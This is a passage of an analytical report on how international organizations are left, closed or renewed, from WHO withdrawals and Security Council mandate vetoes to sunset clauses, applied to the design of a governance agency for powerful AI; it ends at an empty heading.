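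Under Article 56, a state may not leave a treaty that does not mention withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Even then, the state must give at least 12 months' notice. IHRDA, an African human rights institute, reprints the article in full.

The IAEA's Statute allows a member to leave by writing to the US government, which keeps the treaty's official records. The member needs no reason or approval, and the Statute sets no notice period, whereas WAICO's agreement requires at least a year's notice. The departing member still owes its full contribution for the year in which it leaves, but none for later years, and must honour its contracts for Agency projects.

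The IAEA's General Conference may let a member with large arrears keep voting if the member could not avoid falling behind, but it needs a two-thirds majority to suspend a persistent violator. The Statute does not provide for expulsion, so the members could suspend Iran but could not expel it under the Statute.

### How the United States left the World Health Organization

The constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) has no exit clause. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave if it gave a year's notice and met its financial obligations in full for that fiscal year, according to Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May*.

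On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the World Health Organization (WHO). The exit became formal on 22 January 2026, according to the US health department's fact sheet, *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*. The department blames the WHO's handling of the COVID-19 pandemic, its refusal to reform and its lack of accountability, transparency and independence. The US government thus presented its departure partly as a penalty for poor accountability.

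According to Fierce Healthcare's *US to officially exit WHO despite unpaid fees totaling $260M*, the United States had given the required notice to leave the WHO but had not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025, about $260 million. *After 78 years as a founding member, U.S. fully withdraws from WHO* (Stobbe and Shastri, 2026) put the debt at over $130 million, which would match one year's dues. The WHO refused to treat the departure as legally binding while the debt remained, according to Health Policy Watch.

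In May 2026 the WHO's members agreed to suspend the US vote from May 2027 if about $280 million was still unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. The same resolution let Iran, which had caught up on its debts, keep its vote. The threat of losing its vote may have encouraged Iran to pay, but it has little force against the US, which says it has already left the WHO.

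Argentina's case was legally harder because it had made no reservation when it joined. It gave notice in March 2025 and relied on the Vienna Convention, according to Think Global Health. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, advised members not to accept the notice as effective, but the executive board recommended that they accept the withdrawal.

The US reservation supports Tedros's position, since the United States would hardly have needed one if every member could leave. But several Eastern European governments left the WHO early in the Cold War without such a reservation, which gives Argentina's position some support.

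In May 2026 the full membership noted Argentina's letter and decided that "no further action at this stage is desirable", according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*. Petrie-Flom Center's *Making Argentina Less Safe* (2026) describes this as formally acknowledging the withdrawal, while Health Policy Watch reported that the members had declined the withdrawal. The compromise lets Argentina act as a former member without the WHO conceding that members have a general right to leave.

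### What the WHO lost

The WHO cut its basic budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and its headquarters departments from 76 to 34, according to the Taiwanese news report *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026). The WHO had 9,401 staff at the start of 2025 and lost 2,371 of them, about a quarter, within six months. The United States was the largest donor, but other governments also reduced their contributions, so the US departure does not explain the whole loss.

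The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reported that China is now the largest payer of compulsory contributions to the WHO, although its voluntary donations remained low in 2025. In May 2025 China promised an extra $500 million over five years. If it paid in equal instalments, two years of payments would total $200 million, or about 18% of the $1.1 billion cut. 林 reported that there was still no record of any payment seventeen months after the promise.

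These losses show that the US departure hurt the WHO, but not that it made the WHO more accountable. Having fewer departments may mean that the WHO wastes less, or only that it is doing less. Members have also started a joint process to reform global health institutions. The main new agreement since Trump announced the withdrawal is a pandemic treaty. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) suggests that the remaining members may have found the treaty easier to conclude without the United States.

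### The decision to leave 66 more bodies

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from 35 non-UN organizations and 31 UN bodies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), followed a review by the Secretary of State. It lists the IPCC among the non-UN organizations. For UN bodies, "withdrawal" means that the United States stops participating in or funding them, as far as the law permits.

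The list is less sweeping than its length suggests. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that only a handful of them are on the list. Some of the UN bodies listed, such as the UN University, have no member states, so no government can formally leave them. The UN's Scientific Panel on AI, which is not on the list, has no member states either.

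The United States is staying in the UN, where it has a Security Council veto, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes. It is mostly leaving smaller bodies where it has less influence. This pattern is worrying for accountability, because a powerful government that stays only in bodies it can control will have no independent supervision.

### Whether leaving changes an organization

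In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied members of a declining organization can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. A credible threat of exit can strengthen a member's voice. But if the members who care most about quality leave first, those who remain may complain less effectively.

In 2018, Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union. He negotiated lower postal costs and cancelled the withdrawal before the waiting period ended. The threat worked partly because the other members had a strong interest in keeping the United States in the system. A small island state that made the same threat might win no concessions.

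Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news reports and archives and found 488 exits from international organizations since 1914. About 80% were withdrawals and the rest were forced suspensions. They counted 387 withdrawals up to 2022, or between three and four a year across more than 500 organizations. They conclude that withdrawal has not become more common, although they relied on news coverage and may have missed some departures from obscure bodies. About 90% of threats to leave do not lead to withdrawal.

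Governments are more likely to leave an international body when their policies have moved away from other members' and when their power is declining, since they expect less leverage later. Nationalist and populist governments are not consistently more likely to leave. About half of the countries that withdraw eventually return, so departure is often a stage in a negotiation.

The United States has repeatedly withdrawn from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. It announced its first departure in 1983 and returned in 2003, after UNESCO had cut its budget and changed its hiring practices. These reforms were not the only reason for the return, because the US government also wanted international support for the Iraq war. The US left again in 2018, returned in 2023 and is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026. The first withdrawal may have helped to change UNESCO in the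 1980s and 1990s, but 20 years passed between the announcement and the return, which would be far too long to wait for an AI body to correct a mistaken order to stop training a model.

Departures can also spread. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) in 2012, eight other countries followed within five years.

### Whether a departure can kill an organization

In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) examined this question using 532 organizations, 136 of which had died. On average, a withdrawal did not make an organization significantly more likely to die in the following year. Withdrawals by several members at once did not clearly raise the risk either.

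The study's estimate implies that the departure of a founding member made an organization's risk of death in the next year about five times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 20 times. The departure may also be a symptom of decline. The United States and Brazil left the International Tin Council in 1982, when demand for tin was falling, and the council died in 1990. Falling demand would have undermined the council's attempt to hold up prices even if both countries had stayed.

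Economically powerful members left 51 organizations, and only five of those organizations died. The United States alone left 12 between 1919 and 2011, and all of them survived. The study also reports that organizations are more likely to survive after a powerful member leaves, but this conclusion needs caution because the estimated risk of death is almost exactly zero. Such models usually produce that result when no organization in a group died during the period measured. The safer reading is that losing a powerful member rarely kills an organization quickly.

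The study offers a plausible reason. When the United States left UNIDO in 1996, UNIDO lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and restructured, and Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms. The United States did not rejoin, and Britain left 16 years later. UNIDO survived, but that alone does not show that it still does its job.

### How organizations end

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) examined 561 international organizations that governments created between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. These 218 had lasted 23 years on average, and about half had ended within 20 years of their founding. The table accounts for all but one of the 218.

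| How the organization ended | Number |
|---|---|
| A successor replaced it | 61 |
| Its members dissolved it | 58 |
| It faded away through inactivity | 48 |
| It merged with another organization or joined one | 40 |
| Its founding treaty expired | 4 |
| Unknown | 6 |

The 39% figure includes organizations whose work continued elsewhere. Excluding successions and mergers, 117 organizations died, or 21% of the total. Organizations with worldwide membership and those with technical tasks were less likely to die, which suggests that a global technical body for AI could last a long time even if it worked badly.

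The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, lost Germany, Japan, Italy and many other members before the Second World War ended. Its founding treaty had no procedure for dissolution, so the remaining members voted to dissolve it at a final assembly in April 1946. The UN took over its buildings and library in Geneva and several of its functions, and a liquidation board settled its accounts. The members closed the League only after they had created the UN. Governments may tolerate a failing organization for years if no other body can take over its work.

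In 2001, the members of Intelsat, an intergovernmental satellite operator founded in 1964, transferred its satellites to a private company. They kept a small intergovernmental organization to check that the company still served poor and remote countries. An AI agency might own valuable testing tools and hold secret results about dangerous models, so its founders would need to decide in advance who could buy the tools and who would guard the results if the agency closed.

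Some organizations stop being useful without being dissolved. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) studied 70 economic organizations between 1948 and 2013 and classed about 52% as alive, 38% as "zombies" and 10% as dead. A zombie still showed signs of activity, but its members traded less with one another than their size, location and other basic characteristics would predict. A dead organization was inactive or had disappeared from the standard yearbook.

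This measure can be misleading for an organization that has changed its purpose. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), for example, did little to liberalize trade but became an important peacekeeper. Gray's newer framework compares an organization's meetings and activities with its own past record and classifies change separately from stagnation.

Gray found that organizations were more likely to stay active if they could attract good staff and those staff could make policy without constant political interference. Governments can therefore weaken a body without voting to close it, by sending junior delegates, paying dues late and giving good candidates little reason to apply. A dormant AI agency could be worse than none if the public still believed it was checking dangerous models.

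### Who could close ICANN or an internet registry

ICANN has no member states, so governments cannot withdraw from it or dissolve it by treaty. It is a Californian non-profit, and its own board could decide to close it. California's attorney general could also ask a court to dissolve it for serious abuses. Its remaining assets would have to serve charitable or public purposes, so the directors could not divide them among themselves. The Empowered Community can veto a sale of nearly all of ICANN's assets, which gives some protection against a board that tries to sell them before closing the organization.

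Dissolving the corporation would leave open who should run the root zone. The internet would still need someone to coordinate its names and numbers, and a rushed handover could do more damage than the misconduct that led to the dissolution.

AFRINIC, which distributes internet addresses in Africa, no longer had a working board after lawsuits with one of its members. In 2023 a court in Mauritius, where AFRINIC is incorporated, appointed a receiver to manage it, and its members elected a new board in September 2025. Networks across the continent had depended on a court in one small country, although the court's intervention kept the registry from being left with no one in charge.

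The rules ICANN adopted in 2001 covered how to recognize a new regional internet registry but not how to withdraw recognition from a failing one. ICANN and the registries' communities have since drafted rules that would allow withdrawal and provide for a handover of services. Withdrawal would not dissolve the registry as a company. AFRINIC, the African registry, could lose its role in the worldwide system and still exist as a company in Mauritius. A court could also dissolve the company but have no authority to choose the next registry.

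### Why exit favours the strongest members

Withdrawal is most useful to powerful countries, which need it least. They can leave an organization, escape its rules and still benefit from much of its work. For instance, when the WHO helps contain an outbreak abroad, it cannot prevent Americans from benefiting. An organization that loses such a member also loses money and expertise, and the remaining members have to pay more or accept less.

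Weak members have fewer options. Seychelles left the Southern African Development Community in 2003 because it was short of foreign currency and saw little justification for its annual contribution of $550,000. The organization continued to grow, and Seychelles rejoined when its finances improved. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left ECOWAS after it suspended them over military coups, and formed their own alliance. The suspensions gave the three governments a reason to leave, and ECOWAS then lost what influence it had over them as members.

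Defenders of exit can answer that powerful countries also lose something when they leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that leaving damages a country's reputation for keeping its commitments. The country also loses its seat, and with it influence over the rules. The United States returned to UNESCO in 2023 partly because it did not want China to gain influence there in its absence, but only after five years and a change of president.

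If a leading country left an AI agency, the damage would go beyond the loss of its dues. If the United States withdrew, American developers could escape the agency's inspections while competitors elsewhere were still inspected. Other governments would then face pressure to leave too, as they did at UNIDO. The United States would probably be a founding member, so the reassuring evidence about powerful members might not apply.

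The treaty could require a long notice period before withdrawal and keep existing orders to halt training in force until that period ended. Members could also reserve something valuable, such as access to advanced chips, for countries that stayed. That would discourage most countries from leaving, but it would give the other members little leverage over the United States, whose companies design most of those chips.

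## Sunset clauses, mandate renewal and periodic review

A sunset clause sets a date on which a body closes unless its members act to keep it. Treaties seldom include one. Only four of the 218 defunct organizations that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni studied ended because their founding treaty expired. End dates are more common for the investigators and expert panels that the UN Security Council creates, and Russia has twice used one to close an inquiry that most of the Council wanted to continue.

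A sunset clause can apply to a whole body or to just one of its powers. Under a renewable mandate, the parent body grants a fixed term, often a year, and routinely votes on whether to renew it. At a review conference, the parties to a treaty discuss how well it is working, and the treaty stays in force even if they agree on nothing. A commissioned evaluation, such as the InterAcademy Council's 2010 study of the IPCC, gives members an outside judgement but leaves every decision to them.

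### How the default decides who has power

Suppose an AI agency has 40 member governments and needs a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes, for major decisions. If its mandate expires unless members vote to renew it, 14 governments can close the agency by withholding their support. If the mandate continues until members vote to end it, 14 governments can keep the agency open against the wishes of the other 26. The choice between expiry and continuation matters much less under a simple majority, because 21 governments can decide the outcome either way. It matters most under a consensus rule, because a single government can block renewal or closure.

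The Security Council has 15 members. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) can veto it by voting against. The table shows six votes in which the default settled the outcome.

| Date of vote | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result when it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2017 | Renew the Syria investigation | 11 | 2 | 2 | Mandate still due to end in November |
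| 16 November 2017 | Renew it for a year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Mandate due to end the next day |
| 17 November 2017 | Renew it for 30 days | 12 | 2 | 1 | Investigation ended |
| 28 March 2024 | Renew the North Korea panel for a year | 13 | 1 | 1 | Panel ended a month later |
| 19 September 2025 | Keep sanctions relief for Iran | 4 | 9 | 2 | Sanctions due to return |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend the relief for six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Sanctions returned the next day |

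### The chemical weapons investigation in Syria

In August 2015 the Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team from the UN and the OPCW, to establish who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The vote was unanimous, and the Council renewed the mandate for a year in 2016, according to Gulf Times' *Russia vetoes inquiry over Syria gas attacks*. The investigators had until 26 October 2017 to report on an attack that killed dozens of people in the opposition-held town of Khan Sheikhoun. On 24 October, the Council voted on another renewal. Russia, which wanted to discuss the report first, vetoed it, and Bolivia also voted against, according to a UN press release.

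Russia had a reasonable argument for waiting, because governments that renew a mandate before they read the report give up their best chance to demand changes. But it also had an ally to protect in the Syrian government. Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* notes that Russia had rejected the team's earlier findings, which partly blamed that government, and wanted substantial reform of the process.

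On 16 November Russia vetoed a US draft that would have given the team another year (UN News, *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*). Japan then proposed a 30-day extension, which its ambassador said would let members keep discussing the team's future (UN Security Council official record, 2017). Russia vetoed that too, on the day the mandate expired (*Security Council fails at fresh attempt to renew panel investigating chemical weapons*, 2017). The second veto weakens Russia's case, since an extra month would have given it time to negotiate the reforms it said it wanted.

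### The expert panel on North Korea

The Council's sanctions on North Korea have no expiry date, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed a new mandate every year. Russia and China voted to renew the mandate in March 2022 and March 2023, according to Crisis Group.

Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) describes what China and Russia asked for at the next renewal. China wanted the Council's sanctions committee to endorse the panel's reports before they reached the Council, which would have given governments power over the findings similar to what they have at the IPCC. Russia wanted the sanctions themselves to lapse unless the Council renewed them annually. Most members opposed these ideas, but the United States, which drafted the resolution, made some concessions. Under the draft, the panel's midterm report would become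 confidential, with only an oral briefing for the wider UN membership, and the Council would declare itself ready to review the sanctions by 30 April 2025. The approaching deadline had therefore led to a weaker draft mandate before the vote.

Russia vetoed the draft anyway. It told the Council that the panel had stopped doing its job and that the sanctions placed a heavy burden on North Korea's people. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (2024) reports that five governments, including the United States and South Korea, accused Russia of trying to "silence independent, objective investigations" into its own violations. It also reports that Russia was firing North Korean missiles at Ukraine. Russia and North Korea denied any arms transfers. Dawn reported that South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to destroying a CCTV camera to avoid being caught.

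The panel's mandate expired at the end of April (CSIS, *Russia's Veto*, 2024), but the sanctions remained in force (Associated Press, 2024). Russia could end the monitoring alone because the mandate needed renewal, whereas lifting the sanctions would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. If Russia had obtained the annual sunset clause it wanted for the sanctions, one more veto could have ended them too.

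### The Iran snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed the usual default. Security Council resolution 2231 lifted UN sanctions but included a "snapback" procedure. If a party to the deal notified the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments, the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to continue the relief. Russia could not veto their return, because only continuing the relief required a resolution.

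Britain, France and Germany gave notice in August 2025. Under the resolution, nine members then had to vote for sanctions relief, as JNS's *UN Security Council vote advances snapback nuclear sanctions on Iran* (2025) explains. Only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted for it on 19 September (Mishra, 2025). Even if five more members had joined them, Britain, France or the United States could have vetoed the text.

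A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the deal and resolution 2231 for six months, until April 2026. The vote was the same as the week before (Scoop, *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions*, 2025). The sanctions that returned included an arms embargo, asset freezes, and bans on travel and nuclear technology transfers (Massoud, *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran*, 2025).

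Snapback did what its designers intended, but the power to restore the sanctions was due to expire with Resolution 2231 in October 2025. The three European governments therefore had to use that power before then or lose it, while Pakistan's delegate was telling the Council that UN members needed to allow more time for diplomacy. The procedure also could not make every government accept the result. Russia rejected the European attempt to trigger it, according to another UN press release, and sanctions are much less effective if a major power does not recognize them.

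### The UN's review of its own mandates

Most UN mandates have neither an end date nor a review clause. The UN Secretary-General's *Mandate implementation review* (2025), part of the UN80 reform programme, found that the UN's main intergovernmental organs had issued mandates through more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and statements since 1946. Budget documents for 2026 cited nearly 4,000 of these texts as the basis for current work, and more than 85% of those cited contained no instructions on review or termination. About 50 citations referred to mandates that appeared inactive, such as the Millennium Development Goals.

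An end date does not guarantee serious scrutiny either. The review described a tendency to renew mandates out of "inertia", and found that since 2010 more than half of the General Assembly's resolutions on recurring subjects had been very similar to earlier versions. Guterres told the Assembly that effective reviews were "the exception, not the rule", according to Global Issues' *A mandate for change* (2025). Governments did discontinue more than 50 UN committees, forums and similar bodies over the previous decade, but they created more than 60.

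On 31 March 2026 the Assembly adopted new rules on mandates by 168 votes to four, with Belarus, Nicaragua, North Korea and Russia against (UN India (2026)). In *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (UN General Assembly (2026)), governments agreed to include a review clause in every new or renewed mandate, but end dates only "as appropriate". They also encouraged reviews every three to five years. Paragraph 20 confirms that a mandate stays valid until it is fully carried out, it expires under its own terms, or governments decide to change or end it. That strengthens the case that the UN's Scientific Panel on AI would survive if the Assembly took no decision under paragraph 12 of resolution 79/325.

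The wording of a review clause affects how much pressure it creates. In May, commenting on a set of model clauses, the EU preferred one that required governments to hold a review and determine whether the mandate should continue over one that required only a review (EU's *AHWG Draft Templates and Clauses on Mandate Implementation Review* (2026)). The EU's choice is still weaker than a sunset clause, because the mandate would continue if governments missed the review date.

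Governments may also adapt or ignore the models (Brattested and Wallace, 2026, *Progress Report by the Co-Chairs of the Ad Hoc Working Group*). By September the co-chairs had proposed criteria for judging old mandates, but only as guidance, and no review mechanism was operating. The Secretary-General has until the end of December 2026 to list mandates that are inactive, duplicative or complete. The review of old mandates exempts those that create institutions unless governments agree otherwise, so it may do little to close unneeded bodies.

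ISHR (2026) and other human rights groups argued in a joint submission that standardized sunset provisions should not determine how long human rights mandates last, and that victims' views should be paramount in any decision to end one. The Syrian and North Korean cases support their concern, because successful investigations antagonize governments. No government has a veto in the Assembly, so none could end a mandate there alone, but the accused government could still lobby others to abstain.

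### Two bodies of rules that became permanent

The Internet Governance Forum is an annual UN meeting where governments, companies, engineers and civil society discuss internet policy. Governments set it up in 2006 for five years, after which they would review whether it should continue (UN Economic and Social Council record, 2010). Before the first term ended, the Secretary-General consulted participants and recommended renewal with several improvements (UN Secretary-General, *Continuation of the Internet Governance Forum*, 2010).

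The Assembly then renewed the Forum for another five years. *Information and communications technologies for development* (UN General Assembly, 2011) also backed a working group on improvements, such as wider participation by developing countries. In 2015 the Assembly renewed the Forum for ten more years. On 17 December 2025 it made the Forum permanent in its *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* and asked the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding. Governments will hold a wider review of internet policy in 2035, but they no longer have to decide whether to renew the Forum.

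This pattern is sensible for a body that only hosts discussions. Early deadlines gave critics a chance to ask for changes, and governments granted longer terms as they gained confidence in the Forum. The same pattern would be riskier for a body with coercive powers, because members lose the leverage that renewal gave them once they make the body permanent.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how states can lose leverage when they make a treaty permanent. It took effect in 1970 and required its parties to decide after 25 years whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. States without nuclear weapons obtained commitments on disarmament and a stronger review process in return, but they could no longer use the threat of expiry. The five-yearly review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 all ended without an agreed final document, and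 the treaty stayed in force each time. Nuclear-armed states could therefore disappoint the others without endangering the treaty, but disputes at the conferences also could not put the ban on spreading nuclear weapons at risk.

### ICANN's postponed reviews

ICANN's bylaws require regular reviews by teams drawn from its community, including a review of its accountability and transparency at least every five years. The board must consider each team's recommendations and publish its reasons if it rejects any. The third accountability review, which finished in 2020, recommended suspending or ending some of the other reviews and adding a "holistic" review of ICANN's whole structure.

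The next accountability review was due within the five-year limit, but ICANN's board postponed it. The board then amended the bylaws to allow the "pause and reset" that the users' committee failed to overturn in June 2026. A pause can be reasonable if staff and volunteers are still working through old recommendations, since another review team would add more. But ICANN's budget and the board's powers did not change when the deadline passed, so the board had little to lose by delaying. ICANN's founders could have reduced this problem by letting the Empowered Community start an overdue review without the board's help.

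### Whether an AI agency should expire

A sunset clause would force governments to review an AI agency's powers as the technology changed. Without one, they might leave outdated rules in place for decades. IAEA members, for example, approved an enlargement of the agency's Board in 1999 but still have not brought it into force. Renewal would also give smaller members some bargaining power, since the agency's supporters would need their votes.

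The main objection to a sunset clause is that nobody can know in advance whether the mandate will expire at a safe time. Suppose the agency's mandate ran until 31 December 2032, and in November its inspectors found that a leading developer had hidden a dangerous model. If renewal required consensus, the developer's government could end the inquiry by not agreeing to renewal before the deadline. More capable AI would probably make this more likely, because a leading country would gain more by freeing its developers from inspection. A mistake by one of those developers would also be more dangerous.

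This objection rules out a sunset for the whole agency if one government or a small group could block renewal. It is much weaker if a simple majority could renew the mandate, although a majority might still lose interest or give in to pressure.

Founders could get most of the benefit of sunset clauses by putting end dates on the agency's orders but not on its inspectors' mandate. The UN Security Council did the opposite with North Korea, imposing sanctions with no end date and appointing monitors for limited terms. An AI agency's order to halt a training run could lapse after 90 days unless a simple majority of the board renewed it, so the agency would have to keep justifying the halt. The inspectors would keep working without a renewal vote, so governments would still have their evidence when deciding whether to extend the order.

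Members could decide every five years whether to renew the agency's general power to order halts. If they failed to agree, the treaty could automatically extend the power for one year. Unlike the 30-day extension Japan sought in Syria's case, no government could veto this one at the last minute. If members still disagreed after that year, the agency could keep its right to inspect but lose its right to order new halts.

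Snapback could help when the agency lifts a halt in return for a developer's promises. If inspectors found that the developer had broken those promises, any three board members could restore the halt unless a majority voted to keep it lifted. Requiring this finding first would make it harder for governments to use snapback against a rival's company.

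## How draft designs for a powerful AI agency would check it

Three designs for governing very powerful AI are detailed enough to test, and all three protect the leading powers from one another better than they protect everyone else from those powers. The first is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide ban on the most dangerous systems. The second is a plan for a group of governments to build such systems together and vote in proportion to their investment. The third would leave building them to a company with shareholders around the world.

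### A ban led by the United States and China

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in California, and appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until it is safe to build. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require permission for runs above 10²². By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already exceeded the upper limit.

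An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The Council could act only by consensus. It would appoint the Director-General, who would head a technical body, for a four-year term that it could renew once. Either Council member could veto any of the technical body's decisions. Only Council members would fund the regular budget, so other countries would have no dues to withhold.

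The Council can also recall the Director-General by consensus, and Article III states no grounds for recall. The United States and China could therefore agree to dismiss a Director-General for an honest finding, while one who favoured either country would presumably stay if the two disagreed.

In an emergency, the Director-General may immediately change the compute limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research. These changes lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them. The 30-day limit does not cover the agency's most direct power over a developer, which is to order a pause in a particular training run. The technical body can issue this order if it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and the pause lasts until the same body decides that the run is safe.

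The procedure for disputes is fast but not independent. A government accused of breaking the agreement must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the Council can adjudicate. Much of this comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also encourages governments to take cases to the International Court of Justice, but Article XI of the draft leaves the court out. On the Council, the United States and China would therefore judge complaints against themselves, and each could block a finding against it.

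This matters most for the use of force. Article XII allows any member, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb a facility if it has credible evidence of work towards superintelligence there. The Council then reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. If the United States destroyed a harmless data centre by mistake, it could veto the verdict. Either power could also refuse to approve a surprise inspection of its own sites, although the other could still investigate with its intelligence services.

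Other members can propose amendments, but only the Council can adopt them. Every three years, the Council must invite all members to a conference to review how the agreement is working, but they cannot change it there. The agreement has no end date. A member can leave with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It also remains open to attack if it later works towards superintelligence. These terms would discourage a country from leaving to build a dangerous model, but they would also prevent a country with a fair complaint from realistically threatening to leave.

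### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes that governments build advanced AI instead of banning it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out his plan for a joint project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organization that governments founded in 1964 and later privatized.

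The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply. Other countries, including China, could join later. Countries that stayed outside would be "in good standing" if they did not attack members or train models with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's permission.

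| Holder | Share of equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear, because the plan lists influence only as a benefit of membership |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only, not companies |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits to place on its behaviour, when to deploy a model or release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how to enforce the agreement and whether to amend the treaty.

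The plan's main text also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision, so four of the nine could stop the United States. But the draft treaty at the end of the plan omits this rule. Without it, the United States could defeat all eight other founders by winning another 14.7% of the vote from non-founders.

The United States might not need those votes. If companies bought all the shares on sale and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of at most 77 voting shares, or at least 67.5%. That is just over two-thirds, so it could decide everything alone under a rule meant to restrain it.

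MacAskill also proposes physical checks in case the United States tries to seize the project after it succeeds. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. If engineers can make it work, the project would encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The draft treaty also leaves out the kill switches and the divided weights.

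These checks could work faster than a court, but each has a weakness. American forces could try to disable the kill switches in the data centres on US territory before anyone used them. Dividing the stored weights offers less protection while a model is running, because the chips need access to the whole model. The plan also does not settle whether one founding country could use a kill switch alone. If so, New Zealand, for example, might shut down the project over an unrelated dispute.

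The treaty would be an interim arrangement. Members would have to agree permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The project would not have to close by then, and the draft has no provision for members missing the deadline.

### What Intelsat's voting rules achieved

The United States led Intelsat, but its allies had some influence. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), members' votes depended on their expected use of the system. The United States had 60.1% of the votes at first and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the US votes plus another 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days.

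Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%. The European members could therefore delay such a decision for two months, after which the United States could pass it with the support of those three countries. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

The 1964 agreement was also temporary. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, the United States could hold no more than 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. Intelsat also gained an assembly in which each country had one vote.

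When Intelsat was negotiated, the Americans and Europeans both expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans could wait for better terms. AGI might widen the lead instead. Forethought acknowledges in its history of Intelsat that the United States may be less willing to give up influence later if its dominance is growing. US allies could end up negotiating the permanent terms of Intelsat for AGI up to five years after AGI arrives, when they might have very little left to offer. They would be safer with a treaty that fixed the later reduction in US votes from the start.

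### A company with shareholders around the world

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would use company law instead of a new treaty organization. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares worldwide, including to rival governments. In his main example, a single American company leads the field, and foreign governments and their citizens may buy its shares, perhaps up to a limit such as 20% per foreign country.

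The US government, as host, could block a dangerous product or stop development until the company met safety standards. In return, it would promise not to nationalize the company or force foreigners to sell their shares. Other governments could vote as shareholders and regulate the company's products in their own countries. If the company had a legal duty to benefit the public and neglected it, these governments could also sue in American courts. As a last resort, they could seize data centres on their own territory.

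Bostrom's version of a kill switch avoids giving any one country total control. Several countries would each hold a key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would shut down if too few messages arrived. For example, if nine countries held keys and the data centres needed four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to stop the company.

An ordinary company also lacks the immunity of a treaty organization, so people it harmed could take it to court. But wealthier people can buy more shareholder votes, and some shares can carry more votes than others. In Bostrom's illustration, class A shares have one vote each and class C shares have 1,000. If class C made up 1% of the shares and class A the rest, class C holders would control about 91% of the votes. A company could therefore have millions of foreign owners and still be controlled by a handful of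 people.

Bostrom argues that open investment would be more equal than a project owned by the US government. He puts the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, at 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership and 0.96 for a project in which only Americans have a stake. The comparison is useful for judging how profits would be distributed but much less useful for judging control, because it measures who owns shares and not how many votes those shares carry.

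### What AI companies proposed in 2026

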